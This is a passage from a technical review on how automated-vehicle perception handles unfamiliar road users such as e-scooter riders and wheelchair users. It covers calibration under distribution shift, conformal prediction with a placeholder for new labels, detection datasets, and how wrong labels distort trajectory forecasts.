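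Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. If the validation images contain only known categories, T reflects how often the network confuses those categories with each other and carries no information about other objects. No value of T could make the confidence right for those other objects, because the chance that the label is correct is zero, but softmax confidence can't fall below 1/K with K categories.

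If the developer knew about the 100 unseen objects and chose T to bring all 1,100 predictions down to 82% confidence, the ECE would be zero again. But the model would be 8 points underconfident about the known objects and still 82 points overconfident about the unseen ones. The correction would also stop working if the share of unseen objects changed.

### Shifted photographs in 2019

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of how well calibration holds up when test data differ from training data. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five strengths each. The correct label was always one of the classes the networks had trained on. The table gives the median and 75th percentile of ECE across these 80 distorted test sets.

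| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling still helped on distorted images, but much less than on ordinary ones, and its advantage shrank as the distortion grew. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some input values of a model that predicts ad clicks, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.7% to 11.3%.

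Ensembles did best overall. Averaging several networks' predictions lowers confidence where they disagree, and a network that disagrees with the others is more often wrong. Five networks gave most of the benefit, but running them takes about five times the computation of running one, which is a serious drawback in a vehicle.

### Corrupted street images in 2026

Models that answer questions about a street scene in words have similar trouble. In October 2026, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such models, all small enough that they might run in a vehicle. They used four sets of driving questions and added artificial glare, fog, motion blur or lens occlusion to the images. One set has 1,117 questions about which objects are present, how many there are and where. Glare had the largest effect on it:

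| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, glare | ECE, clean | ECE, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 49.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 54.7% | 63.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 23.8% | 22.0% |

Qwen3.5's calibration errors were so large that it was probably overconfident in every bin. If so, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 92% on clean images and 93% under glare. The model lost almost a third of its correct answers under glare, but its estimated confidence did not fall. The same calculation for Gemma4 gives 93% in both conditions. Glare worsened calibration, but these models were already badly calibrated on clean images.

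The effect varied across question sets. On 1,000 questions from French driving theory tests, where knowing the rules of the road may matter as much as seeing the image clearly, corrupting the images changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points, and calibration sometimes improved. On a set of distance and direction questions, Alpamayo's accuracy fell from 9.5% to between 6.9% and 8.6%. Its ECE also fell, from 56.6% to between 50.0% and 52.0%, probably because its confidence dropped more than its accuracy did, though its confidence was still far too high.

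A low ECE does not make confidence useful, either. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving the overall frequency of each category as its answer every time. If 70% of road users were pedestrians, a model that labelled everything "pedestrian" at 70% confidence would have an ECE of zero and could not tell anyone which labels to doubt. DriveFusionQA came close to this on the theory questions. Its ECE of 13.5% on clean images was the lowest of the five models, but the uncertainty score that Mammen and colleagues computed for it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.490, no better than guessing. (That score also measures how much the answer depends on the image, so it is not quite the same quantity as the confidence used for the ECE.)

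Mammen and colleagues also tried an existing method that emphasizes the parts of an image most relevant to the question. It raised Alpamayo's accuracy on the clean theory questions by 7.4 percentage points but worsened its calibration.

### Lowering confidence when the input looks unusual

A single temperature T applies equally to clear and dark images. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (May 2026), Mao, Wu and colleagues instead raised the temperature whenever a separate score indicated that something was wrong. They used a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. A network used each 64-by-64-pixel camera image to predict the probability that the car would still be close enough to the centre of the track up to 50 frames later.

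Their method computes an image anomaly score ρ and a movement anomaly score δ, each between 0 and 1. For ρ, an autoencoder compresses the image and reconstructs it, and a larger reconstruction error gives a higher score. The movement score uses the steering record and the uncertainty of a second network that predicts what comes next. The two scores then set the temperature:

T_eff = T_k × exp(w_ρ ρ + w_δ δ)

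adjusted probability = sigmoid(logit(p) / T_eff)

T_k is the ordinary temperature for a forecast k frames ahead. The weights w_ρ and w_δ come from normal driving data mixed with artificially altered data. The logit function turns a probability p into log p/(1 − p), and the sigmoid reverses it. With T_k = 1, an original prediction of 95% safe stays at 95% if both scores are zero, but drops to about 73% if the scores raise T_eff to 3.

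Mao and colleagues trained on 25 runs under normal conditions and tested on 22,253 frames recorded in darkness, with blur, with noise added to the steering and throttle, or with processing delays. The altered training data included none of these four faults.

| Method | Average ECE under the four faults |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Best existing method tested | 0.184 |
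| Anomaly scores and averaging over altered images | 0.116 |

The new method's ECE under normal conditions was 0.121, so the faults did not worsen its calibration on average. Part of the gain came from averaging the prediction over each original image and eight slightly altered copies of it. This averaging alone gave an ECE of 0.162. Adding the image score lowered it to 0.116, and then adding the movement score made no measurable difference. A steering fault soon took the car to places it did not normally go, where the images were unusual too.

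Softmax confidence barely distinguished the faulty conditions from normal ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.542, compared with 0.830 for the image score. This is good evidence for using a separate anomaly signal instead of trying to extract one from confidence.

But better calibration did not make the predictions more informative. In darkness, the original network's AUROC for separating safe moments from unsafe ones fell from 0.944 to 0.676. Raising the temperature moves a prediction towards 50% but never past it, so an unsafe moment wrongly classified as safe is still classified as safe, only with less confidence. This helps only if the vehicle responds to the lower confidence.

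### How far these results carry over

Calibration got worse under changed conditions in tests on photographs, advertisement clicks and a model car, and often in tests on questions about street scenes, where it was already poor. It would very probably get worse in a full-size vehicle's perception system too, but the size of the error is much less likely to carry over. Mammen and colleagues tested models that answer questions rather than detect and track objects, and they added the glare and fog by computer. Mao and colleagues tested one car on one track with no other road users.

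Zollo and Zemel tested four vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The models had 500 attempts at each set of simulated household tasks, and Zollo and Zemel treated the probability a model gave its chosen movement as its confidence that the whole task would succeed. In the settings they followed over time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task and then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that a model can assign high probability to its next movement even after knocking over the bottle it was meant to pick up. An end-to-end driving network could likewise assign high probability to its next steering command while heading for a collision.

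Zollo and Zemel's best remedy was to average the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which reduced ECE by up to about 40%. They limit their findings to models of this type, fine-tuned for the tasks and tested in simulation, because collecting enough trials on real robots would be too expensive. Even 500 trials leave about 42 in each of their 12 bins. At 90% accuracy, chance alone would typically shift the measured accuracy of a bin that size by nearly 5 percentage points. Measuring calibration on a kind of road user that a fleet has met a few dozen times would be at least as imprecise.

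### When the correct label is missing

Almost all of these results concern changed conditions. A pedestrian in glare is still a pedestrian, so a model can still label one correctly, and its confidence can be too high or too low. Calibration studies rarely include new categories, partly because the usual measure compares confidence with accuracy, and a model has no correct label to choose for a category absent from its training. For that reason, Ovadia and colleagues reported only how confident the models were for most of the unseen categories they tested. Networks trained on handwritten digits mostly labelled letters as digits with high confidence. Temperature scaling was of some use for CIFAR-10 networks shown photographs of house numbers, where it produced the least certain predictions of the methods they tried.

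Ovadia and colleagues' test on bacteria comes closest to the example with 100 unseen objects. Their classifiers learned to identify 10 classes of bacteria from DNA sequences and were about 80% accurate on new sequences from those classes. The researchers then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes, which the classifiers could only get wrong. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. That figure depends on how many unknown sequences are in the mix, so it can't be used to estimate accuracy on a street, but the error is of the same kind.

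Neither of the 2026 driving studies includes such a test. Mao and colleagues leave out-of-context objects to future work, because an image score based on pixels may miss them. Their score averages the reconstruction error over the whole image. If an e-scooter rider covers 1% of the pixels and the autoencoder reconstructs those with ten times the usual error, the average rises by only 9%, whereas darkness affects every pixel.

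Their choice of what to predict does have an advantage for new actors. "Will the car stay on the track?" has a true answer even when the image shows an actor that fits none of a classifier's categories, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. A model that predicts the chance of a collision could therefore in principle be well calibrated around an e-scooter rider without having a category for one. It would still need evidence about how such riders move, which monitoring forecast errors might provide.

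### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to confidence. Instead of one label with a probability, it outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The method works with any classifier, including a poor one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the simplest version:

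1. Collect n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
2. Give each one the score s = 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label.
3. Choose an error rate α and find the threshold q, the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. For a new object, output every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.75, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.25, which for the e-scooter rider means {pedestrian, cyclist}. This is more useful to a planner than "pedestrian" alone, because the planner can prepare for either walking or cycling speed, but the set does not contain the correct label.

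The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new object comes from the same distribution as the 99 examples, its score for the correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the correct label is in the set. The argument fails if the new object comes from a different distribution or if the correct label has no score. The first may be true of an e-scooter rider, and the second certainly is, because step 4 chooses only from the K known labels.

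In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) used conformal prediction to put a margin of error around the predicted chance that an image-controlled vehicle would stay safe. They applied it in two simulated systems and on a physical DonkeyCar. The guarantee covers the average over a bin of similar predictions, and it requires separate runs drawn from the same distribution. For runs unlike the training data, they expect predictions to become less certain and the margins to widen. This seems optimistic, because the margin depends only on which bin a prediction falls in. A confident but wrong prediction gets the margin calculated from familiar runs on which the model was equally confident.

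### A placeholder for new labels

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove how much coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label, standard conformal prediction can lose to new labels. If ν is the probability that the next object has a label absent from the data, then:

1 − α − ν ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − ν

In their example, 100 observations come from a process that produces so many different labels that the next label is new half the time. Coverage can then be at most 50%, although the target is 90%. In traffic, new labels would usually be much rarer. If 1% of road users belonged to unseen categories, coverage would be zero for them but still at least 89% overall, so a developer who checked only the overall figure might not notice the problem.

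Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the set, a placeholder for any label not yet observed. To decide when to include it, they test whether the new object could have an unseen label. The test builds on the Good–Turing estimator, a classical method for estimating how many species remain undiscovered, which uses the share of observations whose label appears only once. If 20 of 1,000 observations have such a label, about 2% of further observations should have a new one. They also compare the object's features with those of earlier observations, so that they don't have to add the joker to nearly every set.

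On photographs of celebrities' faces, where many people in the test images had not appeared before, their method kept to its 80% coverage target. Standard conformal prediction fell short when it had few labelled images. However, the new method's prediction sets can be larger than necessary when no new labels appear.

The joker extends the guarantee only to new categories that were already part of the same traffic but missing from the sample by chance. Horse riders and deer qualify, but delivery robots did not when they first appeared, because no count of rare labels from earlier streets could have included them. Most driving datasets would also need new annotation before anyone could use the method, because an annotator with a fixed list has to put the one horse-drawn carriage under an existing category or leave it unlabelled. Either choice removes the single sighting that the estimate depends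 on.

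## E-scooter riders

E-scooter riders were missing from annotators' lists of road users when they suddenly became common. By 2017, 85 cities had adopted e-scooter sharing, according to *Risk Assessment and Mitigation of E-Scooter Crashes with Naturalistic Driving Data* (Prabu, Tian and colleagues). In 2019, people in the United States took about 86 million trips on shared e-scooters, 63% of the 136 million trips on all small, light shared vehicles. US injuries involving e-scooters rose from 8,566 in 2017 to 56,847 in 2022, according to figures cited in *Real-Time Roadway Obstacle Detection for Electric Scooters* (Zheng, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025).

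Rasch and Pai (2026) note in *MicroVision* that some open image datasets used to train detectors omit e-scooters, while others label both pedestrians and riders "person". That label is correct for a rider, but it doesn't distinguish riders from pedestrians, who move differently.

### A pedestrian's outline and a cyclist's speed

An e-scooter rider stands upright on a thin, low vehicle. Rasch and Pai point out that, from a distance, the rider may look like a pedestrian but travel at speeds comparable to a cyclist's. A detector that processes one image at a time can't measure speed, so it has to rely on outline, posture and surroundings. Sanders and Karpinski warn in *Implications for Interactions Between Micromobility and Autonomous Vehicles* that standing up and travelling on the sidewalk could each lead a vehicle to label a rider as a pedestrian. Location is a poor guide because riders often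 switch between the sidewalk, the crosswalk and the road, and may ride with or against traffic.

*E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) gives a top speed for e-scooters of 45 km/h (28 mph), but most riders go much slower. Prabu and colleagues recorded 203 encounters with e-scooters from a car fitted with cameras and lidar, mainly in downtown Indianapolis. They calculated the rider's median speed in each encounter, and these medians averaged 8.5 mph, with a high of 20 mph. At 8.5 mph, a rider covers about 9.5 m in 2.5 seconds, while a pedestrian walking at 3 mph covers about 3.4 m.

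### Finding the person, then the scooter

*Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) describes one of the first public datasets of e-scooter riders and a system to detect them. The researchers used a car with six cameras to record 83 interactions with riders, and added 229 images from the web.

Apurv and colleagues' system uses two networks. The first is YOLOv3, a general object detector trained on the 80 categories of COCO, which include "person" but not "e-scooter rider". YOLOv3 draws a box around the person, which can leave out most of the scooter, so the system triples the box's width and extends it downwards by a quarter of its height. The second network, MobileNetV2, then classifies the enlarged crop as a rider or not. The team trained it on 18,948 crops, half of them showing riders.

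On 2,497 new crops from a different day of recording, the classifier was right about 91% of the time. But when the researchers ran the whole system on 276 complete images, it identified only 127 of the 171 riders, a recall of 74%. The first test used crops of people whom YOLOv3 had already detected, so it could not count the riders that YOLOv3 missed. On the complete images, both stages could fail:

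recall of the whole system = riders detected as people × detected riders classified correctly = 140/171 × 127/140 = 0.82 × 0.91 = 0.74

Of the 44 errors, 31 were riders that YOLOv3 never detected, many of them far from the car. The classifier labelled the other 13 as pedestrians, and a better classifier could have corrected only those.

The YOLOv3 figures also show how a detector without an e-scooter category responds to riders, which is rarely measured. YOLOv3 missed 18% of the riders and labelled the rest "person". It did worse on pedestrians, detecting 622 of 985, or 63%. The images came from encounters with riders, who were probably closer to the car than many of the pedestrians in the background, so these figures don't show that riders are easier to detect.

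### Partly hidden riders

A parked car can hide the scooter and leave only the rider's upper body visible. To test such cases, Gilroy and colleagues assembled 1,130 images, 543 of e-scooter riders and 587 of pedestrians or cyclists. The hidden share of the person ranged from 0% to 99% across the images, and the researchers often created the obstruction by pasting an object into the image.

They also built a system to deal with the problem. It starts with a different person detector, CenterNet, also trained on COCO. If the box around a person is less than 2.5 times as high as it is wide, the system treats the person's lower half as possibly hidden and extends the box down to include the area where a scooter would be. The final classifier, ResNet-101, was trained on Apurv and colleagues' dataset.

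The new system's accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 43.9% for Apurv and colleagues' system. Gilroy and colleagues report a 15.93% improvement, which is in percentage points; the relative improvement is about 36%. Little of the gain came from the classifier, since putting ResNet-101 into the earlier system raised accuracy by only 2.1 points. The rest came from changing the person detector and the rule for enlarging boxes, but the published comparison does not separate their effects.

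An accuracy of 59.9% is still low, since answering "not an e-scooter rider" for every image would be right 52% of the time. But the test was extremely hard because nearly the whole person was hidden in some images, and accuracy generally fell as more of the rider was hidden. The result is more useful for showing that it helps to look for the scooter in the right place than for estimating how often a vehicle would recognize riders in ordinary traffic.

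### After riders become a category

A much larger dataset, MicroVision, followed in March 2026. Rasch and Pai recorded street scenes in Gothenburg, Sweden, over a year while riding an e-scooter, cycling and walking. The dataset has 8,706 images with 17,032 labelled pedestrians, 4,772 cyclists and 5,091 e-scooter riders. Parked bicycles and e-scooters are labelled separately, because a parked scooter is an obstacle while a ridden one is about to move.

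They trained three detectors and tested them on scenes that none had trained on. The best, RF-DETR, had a mean average precision of 0.726 across the five categories (the paper's abstract gives 0.723). Like the average recall used for CODA, this measure depends on how well the boxes fit, but it also penalizes false detections. RF-DETR's scores for people were:

| Size in the image | Pedestrian | Cyclist | E-scooter rider |
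|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.438 | 0.332 | 0.499 |
| Medium | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.816 |
| Large | 0.869 | 0.932 | 0.950 |
| All | 0.629 | 0.813 | 0.889 |

E-scooter riders had the highest score at every size, so the higher share of small, distant pedestrians does not fully explain the result. Human annotators also agreed more often about riders than about any other category. The resemblance to pedestrians therefore seems to be a problem mainly for detectors that were not trained to tell the two apart. Small riders remained difficult, which matters because a car has to detect them from far enough away to brake gently.

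These scores come from images taken in one city, mostly in daylight and good weather. The cameras were at the height of a scooter's or bicycle's handlebars, so a car's cameras would often have a different view. More importantly, the detectors had trained on thousands of labelled riders, as had the classifiers in the two earlier studies. All of these results measure how well a model can recognize e-scooter riders after developers add the category. They are little evidence of what a vehicle would have done when it first encountered an e-scooter rider.

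Adding categories also leaves some cases unresolved. Rasch and Pai label someone pushing a bicycle as two objects, a pedestrian and a bicycle. One of their detectors, YOLO11, correctly detected pedestrians pushing bicycles but sometimes added an unnecessary "cyclist" box. A forecaster could then receive conflicting labels, much as Uber's software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle. The dataset also leaves out mopeds, large cargo cycles and monowheels because they were too rare, so a detector trained on it would have no category for them.

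### Detectors without a wheelchair category

Research on wheelchair users provides better evidence of how detectors perform on people who are rare or absent in their training data. For *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) collected 383 images from public internet videos and photographs, showing 264 wheelchair users, 209 cane users and about 1,000 other pedestrians. They also added people with wheelchairs and canes to a driving simulator and used it to generate 72,000 images.

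The test used Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines each object it detects, trained on either COCO or Cityscapes. The network only had to label everyone "person", not recognize the wheelchair. The table gives its average precision out of 100.

| Training data | Test images | Pedestrians without aids | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Real | 48.8 | 22.5 |
| Cityscapes | Real | 35.7 | 4.5 |
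| COCO | Simulated | 30.2 | 8.9 |
| Cityscapes | Simulated | 19.4 | 1.2 |

The scores for wheelchair users were less than half those for other pedestrians in every comparison, and the network trained on street scenes did worst. This is good evidence that a broad category such as "person" may not cover everyone it is meant to. The scores are not miss rates, because average precision also falls when an outline fits badly. A wheelchair hides part of the body and makes it less clear where the person's outline should end.

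Differences between the images could also explain some of the gap. Cane users scored 69.0 on the real images with COCO training, higher than pedestrians without aids. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the photographs, which mostly show cane users alone and near the centre. But wheelchair users also scored far lower than both other groups in the simulator.

These networks may have had a little relevant training. *X-World* describes people with disabilities as entirely absent from large vision datasets, but the description of *AVA*, a 2023 CVPR workshop, says only that people using mobility aids are "mostly absent". COCO may therefore include a few wheelchair users labeled "person".

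Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also trained the network on simulated wheelchair users as a separate category, then tested it on wheelchair and cane designs absent from the training data. The COCO-pretrained network's score for wheelchair users fell from 38.0 to 26.0 on the new designs, whereas new weather conditions barely affected it. A network can therefore perform poorly on new versions of an object even when its training data includes that category. After training on simulated images alone, the score for wheelchair users in real images was only 5.1. Training on real and simulated images together raised it to 30.3.

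Five years later, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, tested detectors that had plenty of real examples to learn from. Their dataset has about 28,000 images and nine categories, including wheelchair users, cane users and people with walkers. They trained seven detectors, all pretrained on COCO. The best average precision was 72.2 out of 100 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, but only 14.0 for cane users. The detectors often confused cane users with pedestrians without aids, probably because canes are thin.

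Adding a category seems to help most when the distinguishing object is easy to see. An e-scooter is fairly thin, like a cane, but its rider also has a distinctive posture, and detectors trained on MicroVision learned to recognize e-scooter riders well. Labelling a cane user as an ordinary pedestrian still matters, because a blind person may need longer to cross while feeling for the kerb.

### The missing test

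None of these studies measured whether a novelty score would flag an unfamiliar road user. Apurv and colleagues measured how often one older detector detected e-scooter riders as people, and *X-World* does something similar for wheelchair users. There appears to be no published test of whether a detector trained on ordinary pedestrians and cyclists would report an e-scooter rider as unknown. The gap is significant because e-scooter riders are a standard example of an unfamiliar road user and researchers now have thousands of labelled images of them.

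MicroVision could support such a test. A researcher could train a detector on its pedestrians and cyclists, then check whether the detector gave e-scooter riders higher novelty scores than new examples of those two categories. The training set would have to exclude every image containing an e-scooter, parked or ridden, because removing only the labels would leave riders in the training images as unlabelled objects. The first network would also need to be pretrained on data without e-scooters, or at least on data with a known number of them.

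The test would be more useful if it compared riders only with nearby pedestrians of similar size. Otherwise the score might just separate large, clear figures from small, blurred ones, and a high AUROC would be weak evidence that it detects novelty.

### From the street to datasets and safety tests

Once someone wanted to add e-scooter riders, the technical work did not take long. Gilroy and colleagues describe a system that researchers at California Polytechnic State University and the city of Santa Monica built in 2018 to count people riding e-scooters on sidewalks. The developers retrained an existing detector, RetinaNet, on their own images and used a second network to locate the sidewalk.

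Public data on e-scooter riders took longer to appear. Apurv and colleagues published their dataset in 2021, about three years after shared e-scooters became widespread. Rasch and Pai mention a 2024 dataset of roughly 2,000 images from Charlottesville, Virginia. They found that most available datasets with riders came from North America, and in 2026 they began to fill the gap elsewhere with their own recordings from Sweden. Companies that operate automated vehicles may have labelled riders earlier in their private data, since a fleet records far more street scenes than one research car.

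The delay has been much longer for wheelchair users, although wheelchairs were on the streets long before e-scooters. In *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) built a system that could distinguish people with wheelchairs, crutches and walkers. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes a related dataset of more than 17,000 images, all taken indoors. Liu and colleagues knew of no earlier public dataset that showed people using a variety of mobility aids outdoors in real conditions.

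The images of people with mobility aids differ from ordinary traffic because graduate students who do not use such aids acted out the scenes in a university parking lot, filmed by a camera on a 4 m pole. The contrast with e-scooters suggests that how rarely a kind of road user is recorded matters more than how long it has existed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also attribute the shortage of recordings to privacy concerns and the cost of recruiting people with particular disabilities.

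Safety tests have changed even more slowly. Euro NCAP, which publishes independent safety ratings of new cars in Europe, acknowledged in its November 2022 roadmap, *Vision 2030*, that the sudden appearance of e-scooters had created new road safety challenges. Euro NCAP (2025) announced the largest revision of its ratings since 2009, to take effect in 2026.

The July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* defines test targets for a car, an adult pedestrian, a child pedestrian, a bicyclist and a motorcyclist, but not for an e-scooter rider. Its named collision scenarios cover only the same groups. A car that brakes for the pedestrian target may well brake for an e-scooter rider too, because the outlines are similar. But eight years after shared e-scooters became common, no named scenario includes a standing figure moving at a cyclist's speed.

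## Forecasting the movement of an unfamiliar road user

Most trajectory forecasters rely on both the classifier's label and the road user's recent path, so they may mispredict the movement of an e-scooter rider labelled "pedestrian" even if the car has tracked the rider's position accurately.

A road user's category affects the forecast more in some designs than in others. *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data* (Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) modifies PGP, a forecaster that uses the same network weights and the same map of vehicle lanes for all road users. The modified version has separate weights and maps for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Vehicle paths can follow lanes only in the legal direction, while cyclist paths can go either way. The pedestrian map is a star of short line segments centred on the person, whose lengths correspond to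 the average walking speed in the training data.

With these changes, and pretraining on extra tracks extracted automatically from lidar, the average forecast error fell by up to 22.2% for pedestrians, 20.0% for cyclists and 18.2% for vehicles. The changes probably also make a wrong label more harmful. If an e-scooter rider were labelled as a pedestrian, the forecast would start from a set of movements only as long as those of people walking. The last stage of the network can adjust these movements, but it has been trained to do so only on pedestrians.

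### A rider forecast at walking pace

Austria limits e-scooters to 25 km/h, according to Kegalle, Hettiachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Out! E-scooter Coming Through!*. At that speed a rider covers 6.9 m each second. Suppose the forecaster treats the rider as a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s:

- Forecast distance after three seconds: 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 m
- True distance after three seconds: 6.94 × 3 = 20.8 m

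The forecast is nearly 17 m short. If the rider is heading for the car's lane from 15 m away, the forecast places the rider almost 11 m from the lane after three seconds, but the rider actually reaches it after 2.2 seconds.

A forecaster that gives weight to the observed speed makes a smaller error. In the simplest version, w is the weight on the observed speed and the rest goes to the category's usual speed:

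forecast distance = [w × observed speed + (1 − w) × usual speed] × time

With w = 0.8, the forecast is 17.5 m, only 3.3 m short. With w = 1, the label has no effect, and the forecast is exact as long as the rider holds the same speed.

E-scooter riders often travel slower than 25 km/h, and their speed varies. Kegalle and colleagues had 23 people ride shared e-scooters, capped at 20 km/h, along a set route in Melbourne. The 19 riders with usable speed data averaged 16.7 km/h on a path shared with pedestrians, 18.1 km/h in a cycle lane and 17.1 km/h on the road. At those speeds, a forecast that assumed walking speed would be 10 or 11 m short after three seconds. The riders changed speed noticeably about 10 times each on the road section, 8 times on the shared path and 4 times in the cycle lane, so a constant-speed forecast is probably least reliable when they are riding among cars on the road.

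### When the label outweighs the speed

Modern forecasters are neural networks that learn how much weight to give speed and category, so they may not use speed well even when it is supplied. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) built HAICU, a forecaster whose inputs include each road user's position, velocity and acceleration. In one scene from Tokyo, they changed every road user's label to "pedestrian" with complete certainty. HAICU then forecast that all of them would move at normal walking speed, including two cars driving straight ahead.

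This is one scene with labels set by hand, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But wrong labels also occur in recorded traffic. In a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, Ivanovic and colleagues found that the most likely label changed for 2.1% of road users while the car was observing them. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a known category, but the labels of about 14,500 road users switched from one known category to another. The wrong labels also tended to last. A majority vote over half a second corrected only 1% to 3% of cases.

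HAICU takes the probability of every category as input instead of only the top label. On the Tokyo data, this reduced the average forecast error three seconds ahead from 1.41 m to 1.35 m. On the Lyft data it made almost no difference, because the Lyft classifier nearly always gave its top label a probability close to 1, even when that label was switching.

This approach could help a good deal with the e-scooter rider whom a classifier rates 72% pedestrian and 27% cyclist, because the forecast can cover cycling speed as well as walking speed, and the rider moves like one of those known categories. It would help less if the classifier assigned "pedestrian" a probability of 99%, and classifiers commonly assign such high probabilities when they encounter unseen categories.

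### Cars meeting e-scooters

Recordings of dangerous encounters are scarce. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Mathew, He and colleagues, 2026) used about 10 hours of driving in Indianapolis, recorded to capture e-scooter riders. The extracted encounters lasted 2 to 30 seconds, and none was a collision or near-collision. Testing a forecaster only on such data would measure how well it predicts ordinary riding, which may not reflect how well it predicts a rider who swerves or misjudges a gap.

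Mathew and colleagues created a dangerous case by rebuilding one encounter in a driving simulator and shifting its timing so that the paths of the car and the rider met. The car travelled at 5.6 m/s and the rider at 4.0 to 4.8 m/s. The car hit the rider in all three versions without automatic braking, including one in which the rider tried to move away. It avoided the rider in both versions with automatic braking.

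The braking rule used no forecast of the rider's path. It braked whenever the rider was ahead of the car and closer than a safe distance:

safe distance = max[v² / (2a), T × v] + buffer

Here v is the car's speed, a its maximum deceleration and T a time gap. With the settings listed for these runs, a gap of 2 seconds and a buffer of 3 m, the distance is about 14 m. A rule like this works however an object is labelled, so it is a useful backup at low speed. At 20 m/s (45 mph), however, the same settings would make the car brake for anything ahead within at least 43 m, including people about to move out of its way. To avoid braking for them unnecessarily, the car has to forecast their movement.

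### Unfamiliar situations

Forecasting benchmarks usually assume perfect input from perception, as Wang and colleagues point out, so these benchmarks rarely test how a wrong category affects the forecast. Tests of distribution shift mostly change something other than the road user's category. An early example in planning is *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigkas and colleagues, 2020), which *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) cites for creating artificial shifts from road geometry.

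Stoler, Francis and Oh wanted shifts based on behaviour and risk. They took about 500,000 tracks from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and described each road user's situation in two parts. One part covers the road user's own movement and surroundings, such as speed, lane and distance to a stop sign. The other covers nearby traffic, such as who is approaching and how fast. Clustering gave 11 situations of each kind. The researchers then withheld some of the hardest ones from training in two ways:

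- In the closed-world test, the forecaster had trained on both parts of a situation but never on the two together.
- In the open-world test, at least one part was entirely absent from training.

The forecaster was the well-established Motion Transformer. Its error, averaged over three measures, rose by 5.0% in the closed-world test and 14.7% in the open-world test. The withheld situations were about equally difficult in both tests, so the larger rise in the open-world test probably reflects how unfamiliar its situations were.

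Stoler and colleagues then added one component that combines small sub-networks differently depending on the situation and another that trains the model to estimate how difficult each case is. The table gives the error at the end of the forecast, up to eight seconds ahead, for the best of six predicted paths.

| Test | Model | Familiar situations | Unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | Original | 4.63 m | 4.99 m |
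| Closed-world | With both additions | 4.41 m | 4.84 m |
| Open-world | Original | 4.33 m | 5.15 m |
| Open-world | With both additions | 4.28 m | 5.01 m |

They report that the additions cut the average gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%, but those percentages compare the improved model's error in unfamiliar situations with the original model's error in familiar ones. The gaps are about 7% and 13% when measured against the improved model's own error in familiar situations. The closed-world gap therefore grew, because the additions helped more in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones. Forecasts improved in both, which matters more for driving than the gap does, but those for unfamiliar situations improved by only about 3% on the measure in the table.

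### Moving to another dataset

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, trained three forecasters on one public driving dataset and tested them on another. Their own model, EP, represents every path as a polynomial curve with a few coefficients, so it can output only smooth paths. It has 345,000 parameters, while QCNet, the largest of the three, has about 7.6 million and far fewer built-in assumptions.

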